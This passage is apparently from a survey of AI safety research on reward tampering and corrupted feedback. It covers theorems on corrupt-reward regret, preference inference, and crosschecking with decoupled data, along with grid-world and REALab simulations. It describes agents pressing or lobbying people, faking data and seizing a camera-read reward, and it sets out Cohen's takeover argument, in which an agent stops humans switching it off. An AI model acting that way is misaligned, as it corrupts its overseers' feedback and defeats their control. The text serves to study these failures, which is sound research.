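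Another approach is to compensate the agent for what it would lose by not interfering. Unlike a penalty for coercion, which only has to be large enough, this compensation has to be exactly right. Holtman tried it by changing the reward for an electric car after the button press. With a reward of 2.0, the agent stopped lobbying because it could earn as much after the press as before. With 1.5 it still lobbied for a later press, and with 2.5 for an earlier one.

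Holtman points out that designers would have to set the compensation before starting the agent. If people chose the amount when they pressed the button, the agent could also lobby them about the amount.

Uncertainty about R* may help a little. Everitt and Hutter suggest that an agent planning for several possible reward functions may be more careful about side effects. In the drinks example, the robot could refrain from pressing the person without being sure that they would mind. But if its prior correctly puts the expected penalty at 0.05, pressing the person is still the better policy by the standard of R*. Someone who thinks coercion is wrong whatever it achieves would need a candidate for R* whose penalty outweighs any benefit the robot could expect.

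### Why patience cuts both ways

Information is useful only if the agent still has a decision to make. A robot that serves one drink and then shuts down has no reason to protect a rating that arrives afterwards. If the robot will keep serving the same person, it can use the rating to improve every later drink.

The table extends the earlier case of a robot that serves the same person every day and gets only one answer. The rating is as accurate as the message. The last column shows what the robot gains from a 99% accurate answer instead of a 90% accurate one.

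| Discount factor | Message before the first drink | Rating after the first drink | Gain from pressing the person before the first drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 21.78 | 7.2 |

Suppose the robot can take the shortcut once, on the first day, for a benefit of 0.3. If the shortcut destroys the message, the robot will avoid it when γ is above about 0.27. If the shortcut destroys the rating instead, the robot will avoid it only when γ is above about 0.58, because the rating comes too late for the first drink.

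A patient robot therefore has more reason to protect its data, but also more reason to press the person for a better answer. An expected penalty of 0.1 deters it from pressing when the answer affects only one drink. If the answer will improve every later drink, the same penalty no longer deters it once γ exceeds 0.28. If the assistant in the computer example must choose the type of computer for n later jobs, faking the choice gains it 0.5n − 0.05, before discounting.

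The robot has less reason to press the person if the person regularly volunteers answers. Suppose the person sends a new message every day, each independently correct 90% of the time. The expected value of a drink rises from 0.72 on the first day to about 0.74 on the second and 0.78 on the third, then approaches 0.8. The robot then gains less than 0.2 in total by pressing the person on the first day, however patient it is, because it would soon have learned the answer anyway.

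Each message also matters less when messages arrive regularly. If the robot loses the first message, it is always one message behind, and its total loss over all later days is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 before discounting. With any discounting the loss is below 0.3, so the robot would take a shortcut worth 0.3 that destroys a single message. It would not take the shortcut if doing so permanently broke the message channel, unless it were very short-sighted. With γ = 0.9, it would lose more than 2 by losing the channel.

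## When the data cannot reveal that they are corrupted

So far the drinks robot has known how accurate each message was and what its own tampering would do. Without such knowledge, an agent may never find out what R* is, even if it aims at R* and reasons perfectly.

### A sensor that always reads 1

Suppose an agent can spend each day in one of two places. One is safe and worth 0.6 a day. The other has a sensor that always shows a reward of 1. Either this place really is worth 1, or the sensor is stuck and the place is worth 0. The agent starts out 70% confident that the place is good. After a reading of 1, Bayes' rule gives

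P(good | reading of 1) = 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7,

because a good place and a stuck sensor both produce that reading with certainty. A thousand more readings would leave the belief at 0.7. By the agent's own calculation the place is worth 0.7 a day, which is more than 0.6, so it stays there for ever. If the sensor is stuck, it loses 0.6 every day.

This integrated Bayesian agent reasons correctly and would gain nothing by jamming a working sensor. It would even give up some reward to learn the truth, since a perfect check would let it stay if the place is good and leave otherwise. That is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 a day, or 0.18 more than it expects now. But none of its actions provides such a check. Everitt and Hutter add the same caution to their result about integrated agents, noting that an agent with no incentive to corrupt its data may still prefer courses of events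 that corrupted data make look good.

The agent's belief can change only if the two hypotheses predict different readings. Suppose a working sensor read 0 on one day in ten, while a stuck sensor always read 1. A single 0 would prove that the place was good, and a long run of 1s would be evidence against it. After five readings of 1, the agent's confidence that the place was good would fall to about 58%, and an agent that looked only one day ahead would leave.

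### Corrupt rewards and regret

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put such cases into a general form. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Their *corrupt-reward* version adds a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state. If R*(s) is the true reward of state s, the agent sees

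R̂(s) = Cₛ(R*(s)).

Where the sensor works, Cₛ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so Cₛ maps every true reward there to an observed reward of 1. The model also fits the boat that circled and hit the same targets instead of racing, because its observed reward was high on that loop and its true reward was 0. It also fits an agent that misreads what its supervisor's behaviour implies about a particular state.

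Corruption of this kind is harder to handle than noise. Many reinforcement learning methods tolerate noisy rewards because the errors average out over repeated visits to a state. The shower sensor errs in the same direction every time, so its errors don't average out.

Everitt and colleagues evaluate an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less total true reward its policy is expected to collect by time t than the best policy for the actual process. The agent knows only that the process belongs to a given class, so they look at its *worst-case regret*, the largest regret over all processes in the class.

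This standard can give a different result from the agent's own calculation. In the two-place example, an agent that always stays with the sensor has a worst-case regret of 0.6 a day, which occurs if the sensor is stuck, and no regret if it isn't. An agent that always chooses the safe place has a worst-case regret of 0.4 a day, which occurs if the other place is good. The safe place is therefore the better choice by worst-case regret, but the worse one by expected reward with a prior of 0.7.

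### Why no agent is sure to do well

Theorem 11 in the paper covers the case in which the agent can assume nothing about corruption. True rewards can take any of several evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. In this case, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each process with a mirror image.

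1. Take any process with true rewards R* and corruption function C. Its mirror image has the true reward 1 − R*(s) in each state and the corruption function Cₛ⁻(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).
2. The sensors show the same rewards in both processes, because Cₛ(1 − (1 − R*(s))) = Cₛ(R*(s)). The agent therefore behaves in the same way in both.
3. In every state, the two true rewards add up to 1. Over t steps, the agent's expected totals in the two processes therefore add up to t.
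4. Let M be the best total that any policy could expect in the original process, and m the worst. The best total in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's two regrets add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m.
5. At least one of these regrets is therefore half of M − m or more. Choosing the original process for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

We can illustrate the proof with a robot that has ten hours to divide between baking cakes and standing in the shower. The robot observes a reward of 1 for both activities. In one possible world, baking is actually worth 1 an hour and showering 0, and in the other these values are swapped. If the robot bakes for k hours, it earns k in the first world and 10 − k in the second. A robot that knew which world it was in could earn 10 in either, so the regrets are 10 − k and k, and the larger of these is always at least 5.

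Everitt and colleagues say that the theorem is not surprising, because if any corruption function is possible, the observed rewards have no connection with the true ones. They conclude that designers have to specify how the two are related. A robot whose designers told it that water damages sensors would have a good reason to bake, but it could not have got that reason from its reward readings.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. If the reward depends on features of the environment that the agent cannot perceive, the problem is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out traps (mistakes the agent can never recover from).

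### Why a few faulty sensors are enough

A Bayesian agent may do badly even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but every example that motivated their work breaks this assumption. For instance, a shower may have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. They instead assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt.

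Further assumptions make the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High rewards are also common among the risky states. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of them have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Theorem 16 concerns two Bayesian agents in such environments. One maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other, which they call the CR agent, maximises the true reward it expects and uses the observed reward only as evidence, just as an integrated Bayesian agent does. Both give some probability to every process in the class. Even so, if two or more states may be corrupt, there are classes of easy environments in which the worst-case regret of both agents approaches

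1 − 1/n

per step, where n is the number of risky states. Since rewards never exceed 1, this is close to the worst possible when n is large.

A six-room example shows how the construction works. The robot can move to any room in one step, and at most two rooms have faulty sensors.

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if every sensor works | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
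| True reward if the sensors in rooms 1 and 6 are faulty | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The robot visits all six rooms, reads the sensors and settles in room 6. If the bottom row shows the true rewards, it receives 1/6 at every step when it could have received 1 in room 1, so its regret is 5/6 per step. With a hundred rooms, the regret would be 99/100 per step. The safe states do not help, because in this construction they all give the minimum reward.

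A more suspicious prior doesn't help either. A robot that distrusted perfect scores might settle in room 5, but the class also contains a world with the same readings in which room 5 is worth 1/6 and room 1 is worth 1. The proof requires only that the robot strictly prefers one room after seeing some set of readings. All but a few very uniform priors lead to such a preference.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which may be improbable. If the robot correctly gives the bottom row a probability of 1%, room 6 is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/6, or about 0.99, and settling there is sensible. The theorem shows that the readings will never correct a prior that is badly wrong about which sensors work, but it doesn't show that Bayesian agents usually fail.

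Everitt and colleagues attribute this to each state being *self-observing*, meaning that the robot learns a room's reward only while it is in that room. If a sensor exaggerates the room's reward, no other reading contradicts it. Feedback about that room, received in a different one, could contradict it.

### What the designer has to supply

The robot would have chosen well if its likelihood had identified the faulty sensors. Its designers would have had to supply that likelihood, because the robot never observes R*. The drinks robot shows why data alone cannot replace such a likelihood.

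Suppose the robot serves many people, half of whom want coffee, and does not know the accuracy of their messages. If a is the accuracy, the share of messages that read "coffee" is

0.5a + 0.5(1 − a) = 0.5,

whatever the value of a. Counting messages therefore tells the robot nothing about how accurate they are.

From repeated messages, the robot can learn that the messages depend on something about the person, but not whether they are usually right or usually wrong. If each person sends two independent messages, each correct with probability a, the two agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 whether a is 0.9 or 0.1. The robot could distinguish these cases if it knew that 70% of people want coffee, since 66% of messages would then read "coffee" if a is 0.9, and 34% if a is 0.1. But the share of people who want coffee is information about R*, which the designer would also have to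 supply.

The likelihood also includes how accurate a message is after tampering. The integrated robot that knows nothing about tampering believes that an overwritten message is still 90% accurate. It expects 0.72 whether or not it overwrites the message, so it will tamper for any benefit. But if it tampers, it always serves coffee and gets 0.5. If tampering saves it effort worth 0.01, it expects 0.73 and gets 0.51.

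Smaller errors weaken the preference for clean data in proportion.

| Accuracy the robot attributes to an overwritten message | Value it expects after overwriting | Benefit above which it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the robot knows the message is worthless) | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.76 | It overwrites even at a cost of up to 0.04 |

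The last row might describe a robot that believes it is correcting people's typing errors. All of these robots are consistent with Theorem 27, because they are mistaken only about how tampering affects the information.

Experience can correct some of these errors. The robot that trusts overwritten messages expects about half of them to read "tea". Suppose it also initially assigned a 1% probability to the hypothesis that overwritten messages always read "coffee". Each "coffee" is twice as likely under that hypothesis, so ten in a row, from ten different people, would raise the hypothesis's probability to about 91%.

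But suppose that tampering replaces each message with the result of a coin toss. Half the messages still read "coffee", as the robot expects, so if each person sends only one, the robot will never notice that the messages no longer mean anything. Two messages per person would expose the coin toss, because they would agree only half the time, but they would not expose tampering that reversed every message. The robot can learn how tampering changes the pattern of messages, but not how that pattern relates to what people want.

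A designer can also make the robot too distrustful. If it wrongly believes that untouched messages are only 60% accurate, it will serve coffee whatever message it receives and get 0.5 instead of 0.72. The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's later paper notes that an agent will not learn from a correction that it judges uninformative. This protects the agent from wrong corrections, but it can also make the agent ignore correct ones if its likelihood is wrong.

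When the data are a person's choices, designers often assume that the person is *noisily rational*, meaning that the person usually chooses the better option and errs less often when the difference is large. This assumption provides a likelihood for honest behaviour, but it does not describe data that the agent has tampered with, because a forged choice need not look like one made by a person pursuing a goal.

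### Behaviour fits any set of preferences

Noisy rationality is a strong assumption even for honest behaviour, since people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer a person's preferences without it. They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching.

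In their model, a *planner* p turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's biases and errors as well as their good sense. The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π for every reward function.

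Suppose a person always chooses coffee over tea. They may want coffee and choose well, want tea and reliably choose whatever they want least, or want nothing and act out of habit. Considering more situations can't rule out any of these explanations, because each fits the person's whole policy.

Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any could be:

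- The planner always produces π, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation that fits the person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines of code to π.

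They also prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any explanation (p, R), one can define a planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative. The explanation (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. A Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to R and −R would score every course of events at

½R(h) − ½R(h) = 0.

If these were its only candidates, it would have no reason to do anything, including looking after its data.

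The explanation that people would regard as sensible is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation also has to account for people disagreeing about which choices are rational, and sometimes changing their minds when someone argues with them. A prior based on program length halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a sensible explanation that was 20 bits longer than an absurd one would start out about a million times less probable.

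Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. All of these results also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as putting a minus sign in front of a function take little code.

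Their problem resembles that of a corrupted reward sensor, with irrational behaviour as the corrupted version of ideal behaviour, and they carry over the bound from Theorem 11. In terms of a likelihood, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The formula has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each way of being irrational.

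People work out each other's wishes all the time, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. People cannot have got these assumptions just from observation and a preference for simple explanations, or the theorem would apply to them too. Designers can therefore build some of these assumptions into the agent, and a small number might be enough for it to learn the rest.

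### When an agent can test what its reward is

The agent with the stuck sensor cannot learn what its place is worth from any experiment. An agent that maximises its reward signal, by contrast, observes what it is trying to maximise. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind will test what its reward depends on and, because of what it learns, take control of the signal.

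In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the example sets aside every problem of measuring what is good. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number, because nobody can give it a program that simulates the real world.

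Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. On the *distal* hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box. On the *proximal* hypothesis, its reward is the number that the camera sees. The argument that the agent will come to act on the proximal hypothesis, and succeed, has six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. It will therefore think of both.
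2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and is likely to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is unlikely to have a large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the hypotheses is possible, and costs little according to either of them.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, it is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions.
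6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent will run an experiment, such as holding a card that reads "1" in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts that the reward will still match the number on the box, while the proximal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. Because the reward comes from the camera, the agent receives 1 and drops the distal hypothesis.

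The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the proximal hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent's work keeps the box at 0.6, and the box falls to 0.5 whenever the agent spends its time holding up the card. If the distal hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.1 by testing for one step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 at that step and at every later one, because it can keep holding up the card. With γ = 0.99, these gains add up to 40. The test is then worthwhile if the proximal hypothesis has a probability above about 0.0025, or one in 400.

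The last two premises explain how a card in front of a camera could lead to catastrophe. People would want to take the card away or switch the agent off, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to stop them. Premise 5 implies that there is probably a way to do this, and premise 6 implies that the agent would probably win the resulting contest for resources and infrastructure. In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

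### Objections to the six premises

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope reject the assumption that agents pursue reward. In their view, reward shapes an agent's goals during training, but those goals need not be about reward. A defender of this view gave the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but declines them because they would change what he wants. The monk has formed an accurate hypothesis about where reward comes from, as premise 1 requires, but does not use it to get more reward.

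Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must form hypotheses about what produces reward in the current game, test them and act on the results. He argues that this amounts to pursuing reward deliberately, whatever deeper motive the agent might have. The reply is convincing for tasks like this one, but an agent that treats points as the aim within a game may not treat its reward signal as the aim outside it. Cohen answers that the strategy would also work elsewhere, so training would favour it. That is a prediction about training, though, and does not follow from the premises.

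The two sides disagree less about what such an agent would do. Pope thinks an AI would probably want control of its reward button in any case, so that no one could use it to change the AI's values.

Whether Premise 3 holds depends on what the agent has experienced. Cohen grants that it probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. For that agent, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a far shorter description than one that includes a computer and the memory cell that stores the result. He expects the premise to hold for agents that do economically useful work, because their models of the world will already contain cameras and computers.

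Premise 4 may not hold for a short-sighted agent. In the example with the card, an agent that cared only about its next reward would run the test only if it gave the proximal hypothesis a probability above 0.2, rather than above 0.0025. An agent that has stopped learning would also have no reason to run the test. Premise 2 may fail for an agent that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, or for one that must act much as a person would. Cohen expects such constraints to be less attractive once agents are generally better than people at their tasks.

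Premise 5 may fail if the agent and its operator are in a sealed room for as long as its rewards count, since designers could then argue on theoretical grounds that it has no way to interfere from outside. Premise 6 limits the conclusion to agents far more capable than people, and Cohen makes no claim about when these might exist. His deliberately optimistic estimates are a 25% chance that premise 3 fails for at least 35% of extremely advanced agents whose developers take no special precautions, and a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one of the premises. These are personal judgements without experimental support.

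### Whether the argument reaches an integrated agent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument covers agents that plan over the long term, learn about an unknown environment, and learn their goal from what they observe. They give reward as one example of an observation that tells an agent about its goal. The argument doesn't cover a chess program whose designers gave it the rules, or a system that only imitates people. For assistance games, in which an assistant learns a person's goal from the person's behaviour, they describe a similar failure, but only in approximate solutions.

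An integrated Bayesian agent and the reward maximiser can learn different things from the card. Suppose the Bayesian agent's candidates for R* are that people want the world to be good and that people want the camera to record a high number. The agent holds up the card and the reading goes to 1. Both candidates predict this, because the reading depends on the card and not on what people want, so the experiment doesn't change the agent's belief about R*.

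This removes the reason to experiment, so patience no longer matters. Let p be the agent's prior probability that people want a high reading. With the same numbers as before, working is worth 0.6 a step under both candidates, and holding up the card is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5.

The agent works if p is below 0.2, whatever its discount factor. If its designers gave it a prior above 0.2, it holds up the card from the first day, and no later reading gives it a reason to stop.

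## Feedback about other situations, and what experiments show

A report received in one place can expose a stuck sensor in another. Take the agent that is 70% confident in the place whose sensor always reads 1, and whose safe alternative is worth 0.6 a day. Suppose someone in the safe place can tell it, with 90% accuracy, whether the other place is worth 1 or 0. A favourable report raises its confidence to about 95%, so it goes there. An unfavourable one lowers its confidence to about 21%, so it stays where it is. Before it hears the report, the agent expects

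0.63 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.6 = 0.834

a day, compared with 0.7 without the report.

Everitt and colleagues call such data *decoupled* because they concern a different situation from the one the agent is in when it receives them. In their formal version, an agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and the reward that s′ appears to have when observed from s. Some states may be impossible to observe from others. A plain reward signal is the special case in which the agent can observe only the state it is in.

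### Outvoting a false report

Decoupled data help only if corruption is limited. Otherwise the agent cannot tell a world where every report is true from one where every report is false in a consistent way, which is the problem behind Theorem 11. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on which state the agent is in, not on which state it is hearing about. They keep Theorem 16's limit of at most q corrupt states outside the safe ones. A corrupt state can give false reports about any state, including itself.

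The robot with six rooms, at most two of them faulty, settled in room 6, where the sensor read 1. The true reward there was 1/6, while the true reward in room 1 was 1. Suppose the robot can now get readings for every room from every other room, and that the faulty rooms, 1 and 6, both repeat the old false readings.

| Room the robot is in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported reward of room 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
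| Reported reward of room 6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Four rooms give reports that contradict the other two on both questions. Since at most two rooms are faulty, the four must be right, and the robot moves to room 1. If the robot could get reports about room 6 only from rooms 1, 2, 3 and 6, the reports would split two against two, and either pair could be faulty. With five rooms reporting, at least three would report correctly, so the majority would be right even if the faulty rooms gave the same false report.

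Fewer reports can be enough if they agree. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, at most one of two states is corrupt, and each reward is either 0 or 1. If the agent hears in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, this must be true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. An agent that could observe only its current state would see the same 0 and 1, but could conclude only that at least one of them was true.

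### Theorems 19 and 20

Theorem 19 states when crosschecking is certain to work. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the limit on corruption must hold. In addition, every state s′ must meet at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

An exploration policy can then learn all of R* in a finite expected number of steps. It moves at random until it has received a report on each state from every state that reports on it. It then accepts the reports from the safe states, or takes a majority vote among all the reports.

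The proof also gives an upper limit on the expected time, 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart, taking the quickest route. For the six rooms, with six actions and journeys of one step, the limit is 31,104 steps. This is very loose, since a robot choosing its next room at random would hear all 36 reports after about 150 steps on average.

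The CR agent is the Bayesian agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence. Theorem 20 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 19, its average regret per step falls to zero instead of approaching the maximum as in Theorem 16. The proof compares the agent with a policy that first explores and then uses a known learning algorithm. This policy's average regret falls to zero in every environment in the class. If the CR agent kept losing reward at a steady rate in even one environment to which it gave positive probability, its expected regret would eventually exceed the policy's, which is impossible because the agent minimises expected regret.

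The Bayesian agent doesn't need a separate voting rule. A world in which the majority is wrong has more than q corrupt states, so the agent's prior already excludes it. The designers therefore have to set q correctly. If three of the six rooms could be faulty, a robot that assumed at most two might confidently believe false feedback.

Both theorems assume a fixed pattern of corruption and an agent that always knows which state it is in. They therefore apply better to a house with a few bad sensors than to one where the agent can interfere with its own data. If the agent installed a device that altered every report it received, the reports would be altered in every room, so having more rooms would not help. Everitt and colleagues list corruption that the agent can influence among their open questions.

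### Rewards, human actions, stories and evaluations

Everitt and colleagues use Theorem 19 to compare four sources of reward data.

| Source | Which states the agent can learn about | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward signal | Only the current one | Only if there is no corruption at all |
| Actions of a person nearby | Those the person could soon reach | Often not |
| Stories | Any that a story can describe | Realistically, yes, through many reports |
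| Occasional careful evaluations | Any that the evaluator considers | Realistically, yes, through a safe state |

The third method, learning values from stories, uses novels, news reports and fairy tales as evidence of what people value. An agent can hear a story about a shower while it is in the kitchen, so a faulty sensor in the shower doesn't affect what it hears. The last method, a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, occasionally gives the agent a careful human evaluation of some situation. If the evaluations take place in the laboratory, where the designers have checked the equipment, one evaluation of each state is enough.

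These sources can also be corrupted. An agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness, and a person might choose one-sided stories. An evaluator who misjudges showers will misjudge them whichever room the robot is in, so asking again from another room doesn't help. Theorem 19 covers errors that depend on where the agent is, and Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. They expect agents that combine several sources to be safest, and point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

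### When watching a person is not enough

Researchers had disagreed about the second row of the table, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, the original version of the assistance game, a person who knows R* acts alongside the agent, and the agent infers R* from the person's actions. Some researchers argued that such an agent was safe from corruption because it used its observations only as evidence. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an agent that learns from rewards.

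Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which it fails. The agent can go to either of two states, s₁ and s₂, with certainty, or it can wait and let the person's action influence where they end up. When the agent waits in s₂, it always sees the person apparently trying to stay there. Two hypotheses explain this.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State the person prefers | s₁ | s₂ |
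| Does the agent misperceive the person in s₂? | Yes | No |
| What the person actually does in s₂ | Tries to reach s₁ | Tries to stay in s₂ |
| What the agent sees | An attempt to stay | An attempt to stay |
| Chance that they end up in s₁ | 50% | 50% |

Seeing the outcome of the person's efforts would not help the agent notice that something was wrong, because the person's control is unreliable under both hypotheses and the outcomes don't distinguish them. The agent also can't learn anything by watching from s₁, where its perception is sound, because what the person does there doesn't affect where they go next.

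If the agent considers corruption less likely than accurate perception, it concludes that the person prefers s₂ and stays there forever. If Hypothesis 1 is true, it then has the greatest possible regret. If the agent starts out 60% confident in Hypothesis 2, further observations in s₂ leave its confidence at 60%. But if answers to questions asked in s₁ are 90% accurate, a single answer of "s₁" would raise its confidence in Hypothesis 1 from 40% to about 86%.

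The agent in this example reasons correctly from a misleading view of the person, so it prefers the place where that view is misleading. It does not try to corrupt anything. Everitt and colleagues note that they needed a much more elaborate construction for a CIRL agent than for an agent that learns from rewards, which suggests that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. The example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

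### How rich the data have to be

Everitt and Hutter rely on decoupled data in every agent design they recommend in the 2018 report, including the integrated Bayesian agent. They describe three ways a reward predictor could use such data.

The predictor could look ahead. Before the agent ever switches off its cameras, for example, the predictor could learn that doing so is bad, even though an agent with no cameras sees no dirt. It could also require confirmation, by withholding a high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation support it. Finally, it could crosscheck reports from several situations, so that a single corrupted one couldn't mislead it. Comparisons of past events allow the predictor to require confirmation but not to look ahead. Human actions provide information about possible futures, and stories allow the predictor to look ahead, require confirmation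 and crosscheck.

If the predictor assigns low rewards to every route to corruption, an agent that starts with clean data has a reason to keep them clean. Everitt and Hutter hope that rich data would create such a stable region. A plain reward signal almost never does, because the reward can rise as soon as the agent finds a way to corrupt the signal.

Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich the data must be. Theorem 19 gives an exact answer only for a finite set of states and a known limit on corruption. A city or a household has no such list of states, so an agent has to generalise beyond the situations people have described. Everitt and Hutter don't offer a measure of richness for this case or prove that a particular prior would lead an integrated agent to the right R*. They consider the direct incentive especially hard to remove with decoupled data alone.

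### Simulations from 2017

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on simulated agents. None of the agents described below is an integrated Bayesian agent, so their behaviour can't confirm or refute Theorem 27. But the experiments can show how learning algorithms behave when they don't satisfy the theorem's premises, and whether a particular kind of feedback helps them.

Everitt and colleagues ran their simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. Each agent took a million steps, and the researchers repeated each test 100 times.

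The experiments compared three kinds of agent. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each action, and here it chose the action with the highest estimate except when exploring at random, which it did 10% of the time. Softmax Q-learning chooses more randomly but favours actions with higher estimates. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from all the tiles whose observed reward is above some threshold.

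| Agent | True reward, 1 goal tile | True reward, 2 goal tiles | True reward, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, but its average observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings, so nothing in its own data indicated a problem. The quantilising agents did much better with several goal tiles, though their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 for two or four goals.

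With one goal tile, an agent that chose evenly between that tile and the corrupt one would earn about 0.45. All three quantilising agents earned less, and the one with the highest threshold earned almost nothing. The simulated agents evidently didn't choose evenly, so the results don't match the simple description of the method.

The simulations illustrate what happens to an agent that maximises its observed reward. Everitt and colleagues did not simulate an agent with decoupled data, so these results provide no experimental evidence for Theorems 19 and 20.

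### A world that contains its own feedback

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can alter the channel that carries the reward to the agent, so tampering is impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform built at DeepMind without such a channel. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world doing tasks such as collecting apples, and physical objects in that world store its feedback. In the main version, the distance between two blocks represents the current reward. The agent can push these blocks as it can any other object, which changes the reward it reads.

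The platform keeps the true reward separate from the feedback. The true reward depends on the underlying state of the simulation, and the researchers use it only to evaluate the agent. The agent's designer chooses the feedback, which could be a reward, a demonstration or advice about a possible action, but all of it must pass through objects that the agent can move.

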